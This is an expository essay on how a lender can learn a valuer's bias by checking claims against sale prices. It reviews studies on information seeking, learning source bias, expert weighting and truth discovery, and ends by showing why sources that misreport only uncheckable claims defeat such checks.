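Suppose the lender will make loans on ten unsold houses, one after another, and can't revise a loan once it is made. Its estimate of each house is typically off by about $10,500 without any probes, and by about $6,500 after one exact probe. A probe before the first loan improves all ten estimates, while a probe after the fifth improves only the last five. A lender that considers only the next loan will compare the fee with the benefit to that one loan, and may never probe.

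Sophisticated Learning, the algorithm that Hodson and colleagues propose, plans ahead in this way. It extends Sophisticated Inference, which builds a tree of possible actions and observations and works out what the agent would believe at each branch, but keeps the model's parameters fixed while it plans. Sophisticated Learning also updates the parameters along each branch, so the agent can compare how much it would know after different sequences of actions. At each simulated step, it also reinterprets earlier observations in light of what it would have learned since.

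Hodson and colleagues tested it on a ten-by-ten grid containing food, water and a place to sleep. Their locations depend on the season, which has a 5% chance of changing at each step. The agent can't normally see the season, but a hill reveals it, though the hill provides no resources. The agent knows how the seasons change but has to learn where everything is in each one, and it dies if it goes without food for 22 steps, water for 20 or sleep for 25.

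After finding food, the Sophisticated Learning agent often went to the hill, where it could work out which season it had probably been in when it found the food, and so when to return. A lender can likewise use a sale price to learn from an old valuation. The lender learns almost nothing about the valuer from the valuation alone (0.051 nats), but learns the other 0.754 nats from the price when the house sells.

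Halfway through the main learning period, the new agent survived for 40.8 steps on average, compared with 37.7 for Sophisticated Inference and 30.3 for an agent using Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. The Bayes-adaptive agent also simulates changes to its own beliefs, but it seeks information only for the reward it expects to follow. That should be enough in principle, but all the agents looked only nine steps ahead in trials of up to 100 steps, so the Bayes-adaptive agent may have missed later benefits. Giving information an explicit value can partly make up for a short planning horizon.

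Early investigation also had drawbacks. In roughly the first five trials, the Bayes-adaptive agents survived slightly longer because they spent less time visiting the hill. When Hodson and colleagues gave the agents full knowledge of the environment, ordinary Bayesian reinforcement learning outperformed Sophisticated Inference, probably because the Sophisticated Inference agents kept going to the hill. When they made the agent's preferences strong relative to its interest in information, it initially ignored the hill and guessed the season by visiting places where it expected to find resources. A lender under pressure to make loans could likewise put lending ahead of information and skip probes.

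These results only modestly support the algorithm in general. Hodson and colleagues chose the environment to suit the algorithm's expected strengths, and Sophisticated Inference reached the same level of performance, though more slowly.

### Inferring intentions from noisy behaviour

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied a problem much like separating bias from noise. They simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In their version, noise sometimes flips a player's intended move, so a defection may be hostile or a mistake.

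Mahadew and Shock's agent treats the players' intentions as hidden states and their moves as noisy evidence of them. It also learns how its partner tends to respond to each outcome. The comparison agent also uses active inference but takes every move at face value. Mahadew and Shock ran each condition 30 times for 5,000 rounds.

One partner played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. With 10% noise, the intention-inferring agent and this partner both cooperated in 70% of rounds. A player that always tried to cooperate would have reached only about 74% because of the noise. When Mahadew and Shock removed the information terms from expected free energy, neither type of agent exceeded 20%.

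The agent's early behaviour was a kind of probing. Between about rounds 15 and 25, it could learn much more about how its partner would respond by cooperating than by defecting, and it became about 90% likely to cooperate. Once it had learned the partner's habits, the information value fell to zero and the agent kept cooperating for the points. If noise led it into a situation it had rarely experienced, such as one following a defection, it could start probing again by cooperating to test whether the partner would reciprocate.

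Planning ahead mattered here too. In the smaller set of runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose settings, an intention-inferring agent that planned one move ahead reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in only about 2% of rounds at 10% noise. An otherwise identical agent that planned three moves ahead did so in 63%. Both agents had the information terms, so valuing information did not make up for planning too few moves ahead to see that the partner would return a favour.

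The evidence that representing intentions helps is weaker. In the tuning runs, the chosen version of the comparison agent achieved 57% cooperation and the intention-inferring agent achieved 63%, but their average scores were the same. When both agents updated their models every ten rounds, the comparison agent did slightly better, with 67%. Only the intention-inferring agent received the true noise level, so its advantage in the main experiment may partly reflect better information. The advantage largely disappeared in a stag hunt, a game where neither player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

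The comparison agent never stopped seeking information, because it treated random mistakes as something it could learn to predict. Mahadew and Shock suggest that this is a useful warning sign. If an agent does this in a stable environment, its model probably mixes uncertainty that it can reduce with uncertainty that it can't. For example, a lender that still finds probes valuable after fifty exact checks on a steady valuer has probably left noise out of its model.

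When two intention-inferring agents played each other, cooperation fell from about 60% to 25% as noise rose from 10% to 15%. A few unlucky moves led one agent to retaliate, the other correctly recognised the retaliation as intentional, and the conflict sustained itself. Tit-for-tat has no beliefs about its partner, so it couldn't enter this kind of conflict. A valuer who resents being tested, or who draws conclusions from which houses the lender checks, would be a less stable subject than tit-for-tat. The players also make no checkable claims, so the study is evidence about how to probe behaviour, not about how to detect false reports.

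### Sampling sources that agree

An agent that values information may still choose sources that favour what it already believes. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) models a reader who is deciding between two hypotheses and can choose a newspaper with any degree of slant. In this model, the newspaper that minimises the chance of a wrong conclusion also maximises information gain. That newspaper is neutral when the hypotheses are equally likely, and slants further towards one hypothesis as that hypothesis becomes more likely, so choosing it looks like confirmation bias.

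This result does not justify a lender in checking only where it expects its valuer to do well. It uses quantum probability to describe sources whose observations have no joint probability distribution, so reading the same two newspapers in a different order can lead to a different conclusion. Valuations and sale prices do have a joint distribution. In the lender's formula, the value of a probe depends on the variance of the bias and not on its estimated size, so the formula does not favour probes that are likely to confirm what the lender already believes. Brody and colleagues also assume that every source carries a real signal with unbiased noise, and they warn that confirmation bias can be harmful when a source intends to mislead.

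In their model, the most informative source also isn't always the most useful. Suppose the reader thinks one hypothesis is 70% likely and can choose between only two newspapers. The first would provide 0.031 nats of information and reduce the chance of a wrong choice from 30% to 27%. The second would provide 0.057 nats but leave the chance at 30%, because no report in it could change which hypothesis the reader chooses. Similarly, a lender can learn more about a valuer without changing any of its lending decisions.

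Confirmation-seeking can also come from false beliefs about which sources are informative. For example, Albarracin and colleagues simulate social-media users who expect better information from people who agree with them. They call this "biased curiosity" and stress that agents calculate information gain from their own models, so their estimates can be arbitrarily far from the true value. The agents can also form habits, which keep them reading the same people after the original reason is gone.

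The lender could make this mistake when choosing a second valuer to check the first. Suppose it believes one firm's check would leave v at 1 and another's would leave v at 3. The formula gives 0.294 nats for the first and 0.134 for the second. But if the lender rates the first firm higher only because that firm's figures usually match its own guesses, it may pay for the worse check.

A more basic problem is that a lender already sure of its valuer sees little value in checking. If s² is zero, every probe is worth zero. If s² is 0.01, meaning that the lender is confident the bias is within about $1,000 of zero, an exact check is worth only about 0.02 nats, so the lender will never make one at a cost of 0.1. Suppose the valuer actually inflates every figure by $20,000. If this lender received a free check showing an error of exactly that size, its estimate of the bias would rise to only about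 $800. It would take 25 such checks for the estimate to reach $10,000. A lender that began with s² = 1 would reach $16,000 after one.

Early mistakes can produce the same false confidence. In simulations by Hodson and colleagues, some agents came to associate resources with the wrong seasons, then acted on those beliefs in ways that left little chance to correct them. Reinterpreting old observations did not always undo the error.

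The lender can guard against this by making some checks at random, regardless of their calculated value, or by using a model in which the bias drifts. With the same drift as before, which adds 0.1 to the variance each month, the confident lender's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.11 after a month without checks. An exact check is then worth 0.18 nats, more than its cost of 0.1, so the lender has a reason to check again.

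## Reading the answers and extending them to unchecked claims

The lender can compare the valuer's answers with the recorded sale prices and use the errors to estimate the bias.

### Updating on checked answers

The variance of b after n exact checks is 1/(1 + 4n), as in the calculation of when to stop checking. If the errors average e, the lender's estimate of b is

estimate = e × 4n / (1 + 4n)

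The estimate is a little smaller than the average error because the lender began by expecting a bias near zero. For valuer B's five houses, the estimate develops like this:

| Houses checked | Latest error | Average error | Estimate of b | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| 2 | +0.6 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1.3 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
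| 5 | +1.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

One house is too few to tell the valuers apart with confidence. Valuer A was 0.6 too high on the first house, which gives an estimated bias of 0.48 with a typical error of 0.45. An accurate valuer therefore seems to inflate values slightly. After five houses, the estimate for A is zero, while the estimate for B is more than four times its typical error from zero.

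These figures assume that the lender knows σ². If it has to estimate σ² from the same five errors, it gets 0.285 for valuer B, close to the true 0.25. But an estimate from so few errors is uncertain, and allowing for that makes the plausible range for the bias about 50% wider.

Ten exact checks reduce the variance of the bias b from 1 to 0.024, which leaves a standard deviation of about $1,600. Ten unchecked reports, compared with a base rate that the lender knows is right, reduce the variance only to 0.48, which leaves a standard deviation of about $6,900.

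If B inflates its valuations of unsold houses by the same amount, the lender can correct them. In the earlier example, a lender that trusted its valuer guessed 30, received a report of 33 and arrived at about 32.9. If the report comes from B, the lender first subtracts 0.95 from it and arrives at about 32.0, or $320,000.

### How well people learn a source's bias

People do this kind of updating without formulas, and psychologists have measured how well. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. In each round, a news station showed how its panel of five experts had voted. The volunteers saw four stations, for 28 rounds each, and had to work out what each was like. The last column of the table gives the correct conclusion, under Bayes' rule, from a narrow vote for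 blue.

| Station | Chance that an expert backs blue when blue is better | Chance that an expert backs green when green is better | Probability that blue is better after a 3–2 vote for blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Biased | 90% | 50% | 19% |

Someone who reverses the opposite station's advice learns as much from it as from the helpful station's. At the biased station, a 3–2 vote for blue is evidence for green, because if blue were better, nearly all the experts would normally have backed it.

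In the first experiment, 123 American adults learned the right answer after every round. By the end they followed the helpful station, gave little weight to the random one and reversed the opposite one's answers. Their average response to the biased station moved in the right direction, but after a 3–2 vote for blue they were almost undecided, when they should have leaned clearly towards green. Most participants treated the biased station much as they treated the unbiased ones, so the average shift came from a minority.

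The second experiment, with 111 adults, replaced the right answer with the votes of an independent five-member panel. Each member was right 75% of the time, which makes the majority right about 90% of the time. The volunteers still learned to reverse the opposite station, though more weakly, but they showed no reliable sign of noticing the biased station's bias. Schulz and colleagues also ran an ideal Bayesian learner on both versions. Across the four stations, it did nearly as well with the panel's votes as with the right answers, so the votes contained evidence that people failed to use.

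A bias of this kind is harder to learn because it involves two rates. When the truth is known, each round gives evidence about only one of them, so 28 rounds provide about fourteen checks of each. The volunteers also began with some trust. In the model that Schulz and colleagues fitted to their choices, the average starting belief was that an expert would be right 60% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second. Starting with some trust is reasonable where most sources are honest, but it makes a dishonest source slower to detect.

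The valuer's bias is simpler, since it adds the same amount to every figure. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested this form of bias in *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*. Their 200 participants managed an imaginary art gallery and repeatedly chose between two paintings, sending a copy of the chosen one to auction. An art agency then estimated the sale price. Some agencies overestimated by $3 on average, some underestimated by $3 and some were neutral. Every estimate also had noise with a standard deviation of $3. Participants saw both the estimate and the true price for 24 rounds, then only the estimate for the next 48, although their pay still depended on the true price.

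To correct fully for the bias, participants needed to subtract $3 from the high estimates and add $3 to the low ones. Vidal-Perez and colleagues inferred from the participants' choices that they subtracted about $1.90 and added about $0.95, compared with how they treated neutral agencies. The difference between those two corrections could easily be due to chance. The participants learned equally fast from all three kinds of agency, so they were right to the extent that they shifted the biased estimates instead of simply giving them less weight, but they shifted them too little.

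Some undercorrection is rational. If each agency supplied half of the first 24 estimates, a Bayesian who expected biases to be spread around zero by about $3 would correct by about $2.77. Only a Bayesian who began nearly certain that agencies were neutral would correct by as little as the participants did. Vidal-Perez and colleagues think participants may have begun with that belief, and suggest that a longer period with true prices might have helped.

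Hiding the true prices also made the participants worse at classifying the agencies, which they had done fairly well at first. A neutral agency that shared its rounds with an overestimating one came to look like an underestimator, and one that shared them with an underestimating agency came to look like an overestimator. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose that undercorrection was the cause. People who don't subtract enough from high estimates come to believe that the paintings are worth more than they are, so an accurate estimate looks low. Similarly, a lender that doesn't correct enough for valuer B's bias can overestimate local prices and think valuer A's estimates are too low.

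Participants also picked the better painting less often while the true prices were visible than afterwards, by 6.5 percentage points, apparently because they were busy studying the agencies. In simulations, they would have earned more by ignoring bias altogether. That result depends on the task, in which each bias shifted the estimated prices of all the paintings equally and so left their ranking almost unchanged. A lender, however, needs to know what a house is worth, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues mention pricing a house as a case where correcting for bias should help.

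People who know how reliable a source is may still fail to take that into account. In an experiment in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 people chose between slot machines and heard the outcomes only from computer agents. They knew how often each agent told the truth. One agent was truthful half the time, so its reports carried no information, but people still learned from them. The agents lied at random, so the experiment tested how people respond to noise rather than bias.

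A receiver can also respond to a source's poor record by checking more of its claims. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, gave children aged four to six an electronic book of twelve statements about animals. Half the children were given only true statements, while the other half were given four that were plainly false, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. The next chapter stated that all "zorpies", a kind of alien, have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The children could lift the glasses of as many of the twenty zorpies as they liked before deciding whether this was true. Those who had been given false statements checked 6.63 zorpies on average, compared with 2.17 for the others.

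In a second study with 62 children, the share of animal statements that were false ranged from none to 80%, and the children checked more zorpies when the share was higher. Each statement came from a different voice and search result, so the children were judging the whole setting rather than one speaker.

The zorpie claim was true, so the extra checks found no exceptions, but they would have mattered if it had been false. If two of the twenty zorpies had been exceptions, a child who checked two zorpies would have had a 19% chance of finding at least one exception, and a child who checked seven would have had a 59% chance. Orticio and colleagues caution that the errors in their study were blatant, and that errors children can't detect would probably not affect how much they check.

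The children had no evidence that a book's accuracy about animals predicts its accuracy about aliens. They assumed that it does, as the lender does when it applies an estimate from sold houses to unsold ones.

### From checked claims to unchecked ones

Let the valuer have two biases, one on houses that the lender can check and one on houses that it can't. Each has prior variance s², and the lender believes that they go together with a correlation of ρ, the transfer correlation. With normal distributions, the lender can split the bias on unchecked houses into two parts:

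bias on unchecked houses = ρ × (bias on checked houses) + remainder

The remainder has a variance of s²(1 − ρ²) and is unrelated to the bias on checked houses. Checks reduce the lender's uncertainty about the first part and have no effect on the remainder. If Vₙ is the variance of the checked bias after n checks, then

variance of the unchecked bias = ρ² × Vₙ + s²(1 − ρ²)

As n grows, Vₙ goes to zero and s²(1 − ρ²) is left. No number of checks gets the variance below that floor.

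| Exact checks | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 1 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves the lender with about $4,400 of uncertainty about the unchecked bias, compared with $10,000 before any checks. At a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty is $8,700. To reduce it to $1,000, the lender would need unlimited checks and a correlation of 0.995.

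The lender also shrinks its estimate for unchecked houses by multiplying the estimate for checked houses by ρ. Valuer B's 0.95 becomes 0.86 at ρ = 0.9, 0.48 at ρ = 0.5 and 0 at ρ = 0. When ρ = 0, valuer A's accurate figures on sold houses are also no reason to trust its figures on the others.

The lender chose its probes using an information-gain formula with ρ set to 1. A lower ρ can change how many checks are worth buying. In the earlier example with a hundred unsold houses, the lender should still buy three checks if ρ is 0.9, but only one if ρ is 0.5.

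Unchecked reports on unsold houses can reveal more about the unchecked bias than exact checks on sold houses, even though each report is weaker evidence. Ten such reports, with a trusted base rate, reduce the variance of the unchecked bias to 0.48. If ρ is 0.5, unlimited exact checks on sold houses reduce it only to 0.75. If ρ is 0.9, those checks reduce it more than the reports do until the lender has about forty reports. However, a trusted base rate is hard to get because houses that never sell have no sale prices to record.

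Even the floor may be too low, because it assumes that the two biases have the same prior variance. A valuer who sees sale prices can notice and correct mistakes on houses that sell, but has no such feedback on the rest. If the unchecked bias has a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, the floor at ρ = 0.9 rises from 0.19 to 0.76.

The lender can't learn ρ no matter how often it checks this valuer, because the checks measure only the valuer's bias on houses whose values can be checked. It can estimate ρ from other valuers instead. Suppose it finds twenty who valued both houses that sold at once and houses that sold only decades later, and their biases on the two groups have a correlation of 0.5. With only twenty valuers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77, which puts the floor anywhere from 0.99 down to 0.40. All those houses did eventually sell, so they may be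 a poor guide to houses that never will.

Otherwise the lender has to reason about why the valuer inflates its valuations. If it uses an out-of-date price index, the same index goes into every valuation, so ρ should be high. If it wants to please a broker who sends it business, the bias depends on whose house it is, and ρ could be almost anything.

### Seed questions for experts

Analysts who consult experts about dangerous or expensive matters rely on this kind of transfer. The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, scores experts on "seed questions", whose answers can be checked, and uses the scores to weight their answers to other questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews seventeen years of its use. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the model was an important aid to decisions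 during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain how the scoring works. A seed question is a question from the expert's own field whose answer the expert doesn't know at the time, but the analysts know or will learn later. Experts answer with ranges and receive two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability of results at least as bad as theirs if their ranges had been right. For example, if seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the probability is about 1 in 110,000. The second, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts below a threshold of accuracy get no weight.

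The method gives experts weights but never adjusts their answers. An expert who is always 20% too high loses influence, like the valuer whose reports the lender discounted without subtracting the inflation. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, uses an example for another purpose that shows how much information this can waste. Two imaginary forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, on 15% of those given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Cooke calls the second forecaster wildly inaccurate statistically, and objects that a common scoring rule rates it higher. But a receiver who had spotted the pattern would much prefer the second forecaster, because they could tell from its forecasts exactly which days would be wet.

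In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the scoring encourages experts to report honestly on each question, and whether the weights work on questions that were not used to set them. To test the second, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. The weighted combination beat a plain average of the experts in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

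Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against the weights. In his example, one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. Removing a head likewise lowers the probability given to the missing head, so the method makes the weights look worse every time.

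Cooke instead split the seed questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. Thirteen studies had enough questions for this, which gave 26 comparisons, and the weighted combination did better in 20 of them. He put the probability of that result at 0.0012 if the weights made no difference, although this calculation treats the two tests of each panel as independent.

Colson and Cooke later reviewed 33 newer studies. The weighted combination beat the plain average in 32 of them when tested on the same seed questions used to set the weights. When 80% of the seed questions were used to set the weights and the rest were held out for testing, it did better in 26. Part of its apparent advantage therefore came from testing the weights on the data that produced them. In one study, the weighted combination did better than the plain average on its own seed questions but worse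 on held-out ones, whatever the size of the split.

On held-out questions, the weighted combination was about twice as informative as the plain average, but its statistical accuracy score was about three-quarters as high. Weighting therefore helps someone who needs narrower ranges, but it may not help someone who mainly worries that the range will miss the truth.

Cooke devised the method and took part in both of these replies, so other people's results matter. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for the weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried almost every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies and found a significant advantage. On balance, the evidence favours the weights, but by a smaller margin than their performance on their own seed questions suggests.

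All these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions, so they show only that an expert who does well on some checkable questions tends to do well on others. The analysts consulted the experts to answer different questions, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the answers to those rarely become known. Analysts choose seed questions from the same field to try to make ρ high, but cross-validation can't measure whether they succeeded.

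### One reliability for every claim

Computer scientists build the same assumption into truth-discovery algorithms, which try to identify the truth when databases or websites disagree. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm first gives all sources equal weight and takes a vote on each fact. It then gives more weight to the sources that agreed with the results, votes again, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

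Most of these algorithms assume that a source is equally likely to be right about every item. Li and colleagues call this the source consistency assumption and consider it reasonable in many applications. In the lender's terms, it sets ρ to 1. The algorithm can then estimate how often a source is right from facts that are easy to check and apply that estimate to facts that are hard to check.

Most of the algorithms also use no verified answers. They judge each source by its agreement with the others, so they can go wrong when most sources share an error. In one task that Li and colleagues cite, only one or two of eighteen systems produced 62% of the true answers. Even a few verified facts give the algorithm a better starting point, and researchers have found that they improve the results.

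The consistency assumption fails in ordinary cases. Vidal-Perez and colleagues point out that a newspaper can report accurately on finance and be biased on the environment. Li and colleagues note that the assumption becomes less plausible as a source makes more claims. They describe algorithms that give a source a separate reliability for each group of items, or treat one website as several sources.

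Separate estimates are less precise because they divide the same checks among more unknowns. Suppose the lender makes ten exact checks, two in each of five districts. If it assumes the bias is the same everywhere, the variance of that bias after the checks is 0.024. If it treats the districts as unrelated, the variance is 0.11 in each of the five and still 1 in a sixth district with no checks. If it assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the biases in any two districts, the variance is 0.07 in each of the five and 0.14 in the sixth.

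That last figure is lower than the floor of 0.19 because checks in several districts let the lender separate what is peculiar to one district from what the valuer does everywhere. Ten checks in a single district would have left the variance in the sixth at 0.21, and further checks there could never have reduced it below 0.19. With enough districts, the floor for a new one falls from 1 − ρ² to 1 − ρ, which is 0.10 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.50 at a correlation of 0.5. A lender should therefore spread its checks over as many kinds of house as it can. This helps with unsold houses only if the valuer treats them as one more kind, related to the others in the same way.

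The sources in this research were mostly not trying to evade the test. The news stations and art agencies were computer programs that erred at the same rate in every round, whether or not anyone would see the truth. The mistakes in the children's book were meant to be noticed. Websites are often careless or out of date, or copy from one another, and such faults tend to affect many items alike. An analyst can't use seed questions to detect an expert who answers them more carefully than the rest. If results from checkable questions have carried over well to unchecked claims for sources like these, that is some reason to expect a high ρ from another source of the same sort, but not from one that can recognise the checkable questions and set ρ to zero on purpose.

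## How a source that lies only where it cannot be checked defeats the test

Suppose the valuer reports honestly on every house that is likely to sell and adds $20,000 to the valuation of each of the others. Ten checks against exact sale prices would show errors averaging about zero. A lender that assumes the bias is the same on every house would estimate it at zero, give or take about $1,600, and then lend against the unsold houses at valuations $20,000 too high.

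A selective misreporter reports truthfully on claims it believes are checkable and misreports on the others. A uniform misreporter misreports at the same rate on both. Probes work well against uniform misreporters, but they can't distinguish a selective misreporter from an honest source.

### Why the odds never move

Let H be the hypothesis that the source is honest and S the hypothesis that it is a selective misreporter. The receiver asks a checkable question, gets the answer a and looks up the truth. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

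P(H | a) / P(S | a) = [ P(H) / P(S) ] × [ P(a | H) / P(a | S) ]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the answer is from one type of source than from the other. By definition, a selective misreporter answers checkable questions as an honest source would. Every possible answer is therefore equally probable under H and S, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

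Each question multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 1, so a series of questions of any length leaves the starting odds unchanged. Choosing later questions in light of earlier answers does not help the receiver, because each ratio is 1 whatever the earlier answers were. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it leaves every possible prior belief unchanged, and notes that this happens exactly when the signal is equally likely in every state of the world.

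No answer to the probe changes the odds between H and S, so the probe cannot help tell these two types of source apart.

The argument requires only that both types give the same answers to the checkable questions with the same probabilities, whether or not those answers are correct. If honest valuers are typically off by $5,000 on sold houses, a selective misreporter has to be off by about that much too. One that copied its figures for those houses from the land registry would give itself away by being too accurate.

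### An example with three types

Suppose each question has a right answer, such as whether a house is worth more than $300,000, and an honest source always gives it. The receiver thinks there is a 60% chance the source is honest, a 20% chance it is a selective misreporter and a 20% chance it is a uniform misreporter that is wrong 30% of the time. The source then passes ten checks in a row, which a uniform misreporter would do only 2.8% of the time.

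| Type of source | Prior | After ten passed checks | Prior without the selective type | After ten passed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.75 | 0.991 |
| Selective misreporter | 0.20 | 0.248 | – | – |
| Uniform misreporter | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.009 |

The checks have practically ruled out the uniform misreporter. The odds of an honest source to a selective one are still 3 to 1, and both types have become more probable because they share the probability that the uniform misreporter lost.

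The first checkable question is expected to give the receiver 0.105 nats of information about the source's type. After the source has passed ten checks, another question is expected to give only 0.011 nats. All of this information comes from the chance of exposing a uniform misreporter. Once the receiver has ruled that type out, about 0.56 nats of uncertainty remain about whether the source is honest or selective, and no checkable question can reduce it.

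Passing checks has little effect on how trustworthy the source's unchecked claims are. If a selective misreporter answers every uncheckable question falsely, the chance that the next such answer is false falls only from 26% to 25% after ten passes. Passing can even make unchecked answers less trustworthy. If the uniform misreporter were wrong only 10% of the time, the chance of a false answer would start at 22% and rise towards 25% as the source passed more checks, because the passes would tend to rule out a mildly unreliable source while leaving a very unreliable one possible.

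The last two columns show a receiver that never considered selective misreporting. It starts with the same 3 to 1 odds between the two types it does consider and ends up 99% sure that the source is honest.

In the first case, the test is uninformative, but the receiver knows it. Its 25% doubt is accurate, and it can act on that doubt by lending less on unsold houses. In the second, the test is misleading because the receiver's model leaves out selective misreporters. Of 100 sources distributed according to the original priors, about 81 would pass all ten checks. About twenty of those 81 would be selective misreporters, but the receiver with the incomplete model would expect fewer than one to be dishonest. Adding the missing type to the model corrects this false confidence but doesn't help the receiver identify the selective misreporters.

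### What the source needs to get away with it

First, the source has to know which claims the receiver can check. Suppose it occasionally misjudges this and gives a false answer to 5% of checkable questions. If honest sources never err, each passed check has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95 in favour of honesty. Starting from odds of 3 to 1 that the source is honest, the receiver would need 69 passed checks to reach 99 to 1. If the source slipped on only 1% of checkable questions, the receiver would need 348. A single wrong answer would expose the source, but one that rarely slips can survive any test of ordinary length.

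A source that lies selectively must also keep track of which answers are lies and avoid leaving a pattern. If two identical houses stand side by side and only one is for sale, a valuer who inflates only the other's valuation must explain why it is $20,000 higher. Hiding the pattern is easier when the checkable and uncheckable claims concern different things, because nobody would expect the answers to match. A source can also treat the two kinds of claim differently without planning to. If clients complain only about valuations of houses that sell, a valuer may become less careful about houses that don't.

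Finally, misreporting must be profitable. Suppose the valuer earns an extra $500 for each inflated figure and would lose future work worth $50,000 if the lender ever caught one. Inflating a valuation is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. A house that nobody expected to be sold can come onto the market when its owner dies unexpectedly, so the valuer might decide that inflating even the "unsold" houses is too risky. A larger bribe would change that decision, as would a shorter remaining career, which would leave less future work to lose.

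### What checking still achieves

If a valuer is valuing a hundred houses and believes the lender can check eighty of the valuations, the lender gets eighty honest valuations. The valuer's honesty depends on that belief, so a sale price that the lender could look up but never does still keeps a valuation honest, as long as the valuer expects the lender to look.

This gives probes a value that the epistemic term leaves out. A lender that calculated only information gain would stop checking after a long run of passes, because little was left to learn. Once the valuer noticed, it could start inflating the figures the lender used to check, too. The lender can count the benefit of deterring this in the pragmatic part of expected free energy, but only if its model represents how the valuer responds to checks. The formulas for choosing probes leave this response out because they treat the valuer's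 bias as a fixed hidden state.

### Messages that the receiver can and cannot verify

By the early 1980s, economists had worked out what to expect from a source when its claims can be checked and when they can't. The standard theory for claims that nobody can verify comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. Talking takes no effort and carries no direct penalty, so such models are known as cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other is doing, the sender in effect divides the possible values into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in.

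A version of the lender's problem shows why. Suppose prices are evenly spread from $200,000 to $400,000, and the valuer wants the lender's estimate to be exactly $20,000 above the true price, disliking overshooting and undershooting equally. If the lender believed the reports, the valuer would add $20,000, and if the lender subtracted $20,000 to correct for this, the valuer would add $40,000. Reports of exact figures are therefore never stable, but a coarser report can be. The valuer says either "below $260,000" or "above $260,000", and the lender estimates $230,000 or $330,000, the middle of each range. For a house worth exactly $260,000, the valuer wants an estimate of $280,000, and both estimates miss that by $50,000. The valuer prefers the lower estimate for any cheaper house and the higher estimate for any more expensive one, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

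In this equilibrium, the lender's estimates are right on average because the lender has allowed for the valuer's motive. But they are typically off by about $35,000, compared with $58,000 if the valuer said nothing and almost zero if the valuer told the truth. Even a receiver that understands the game loses most of the detail in what the sender knows.

Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer. In the example, a valuer who wanted the figures to be only $5,000 too high could credibly distinguish four ranges, while one who wanted them to be $50,000 too high could convey nothing. The example also shows a limit of the earlier advice to estimate a bias and subtract it. Subtraction works for a valuer with an out-of-date price index, who will keep making the same error, but not for one who responds by raising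 the figures further.

Verifiable claims lead to a very different result. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) credits this approach to Milgrom and to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In their models, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Milgrom's example is a salesman who knows a product's quality and earns more commission when the customer buys more. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase, and notes that Grossman's argument is essentially the same.

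Suppose houses have survey grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and buyers assume that a seller who doesn't show the survey has an average house, grade 3. Sellers of houses graded 4 and 5 then show their surveys. Buyers now assume that a house without a survey is grade 2, the average of those left, so sellers with grade 3 show theirs too. This repeats until only sellers with grade 1 have no reason to show their surveys. Buyers then assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, so sellers disclose everything that matters.

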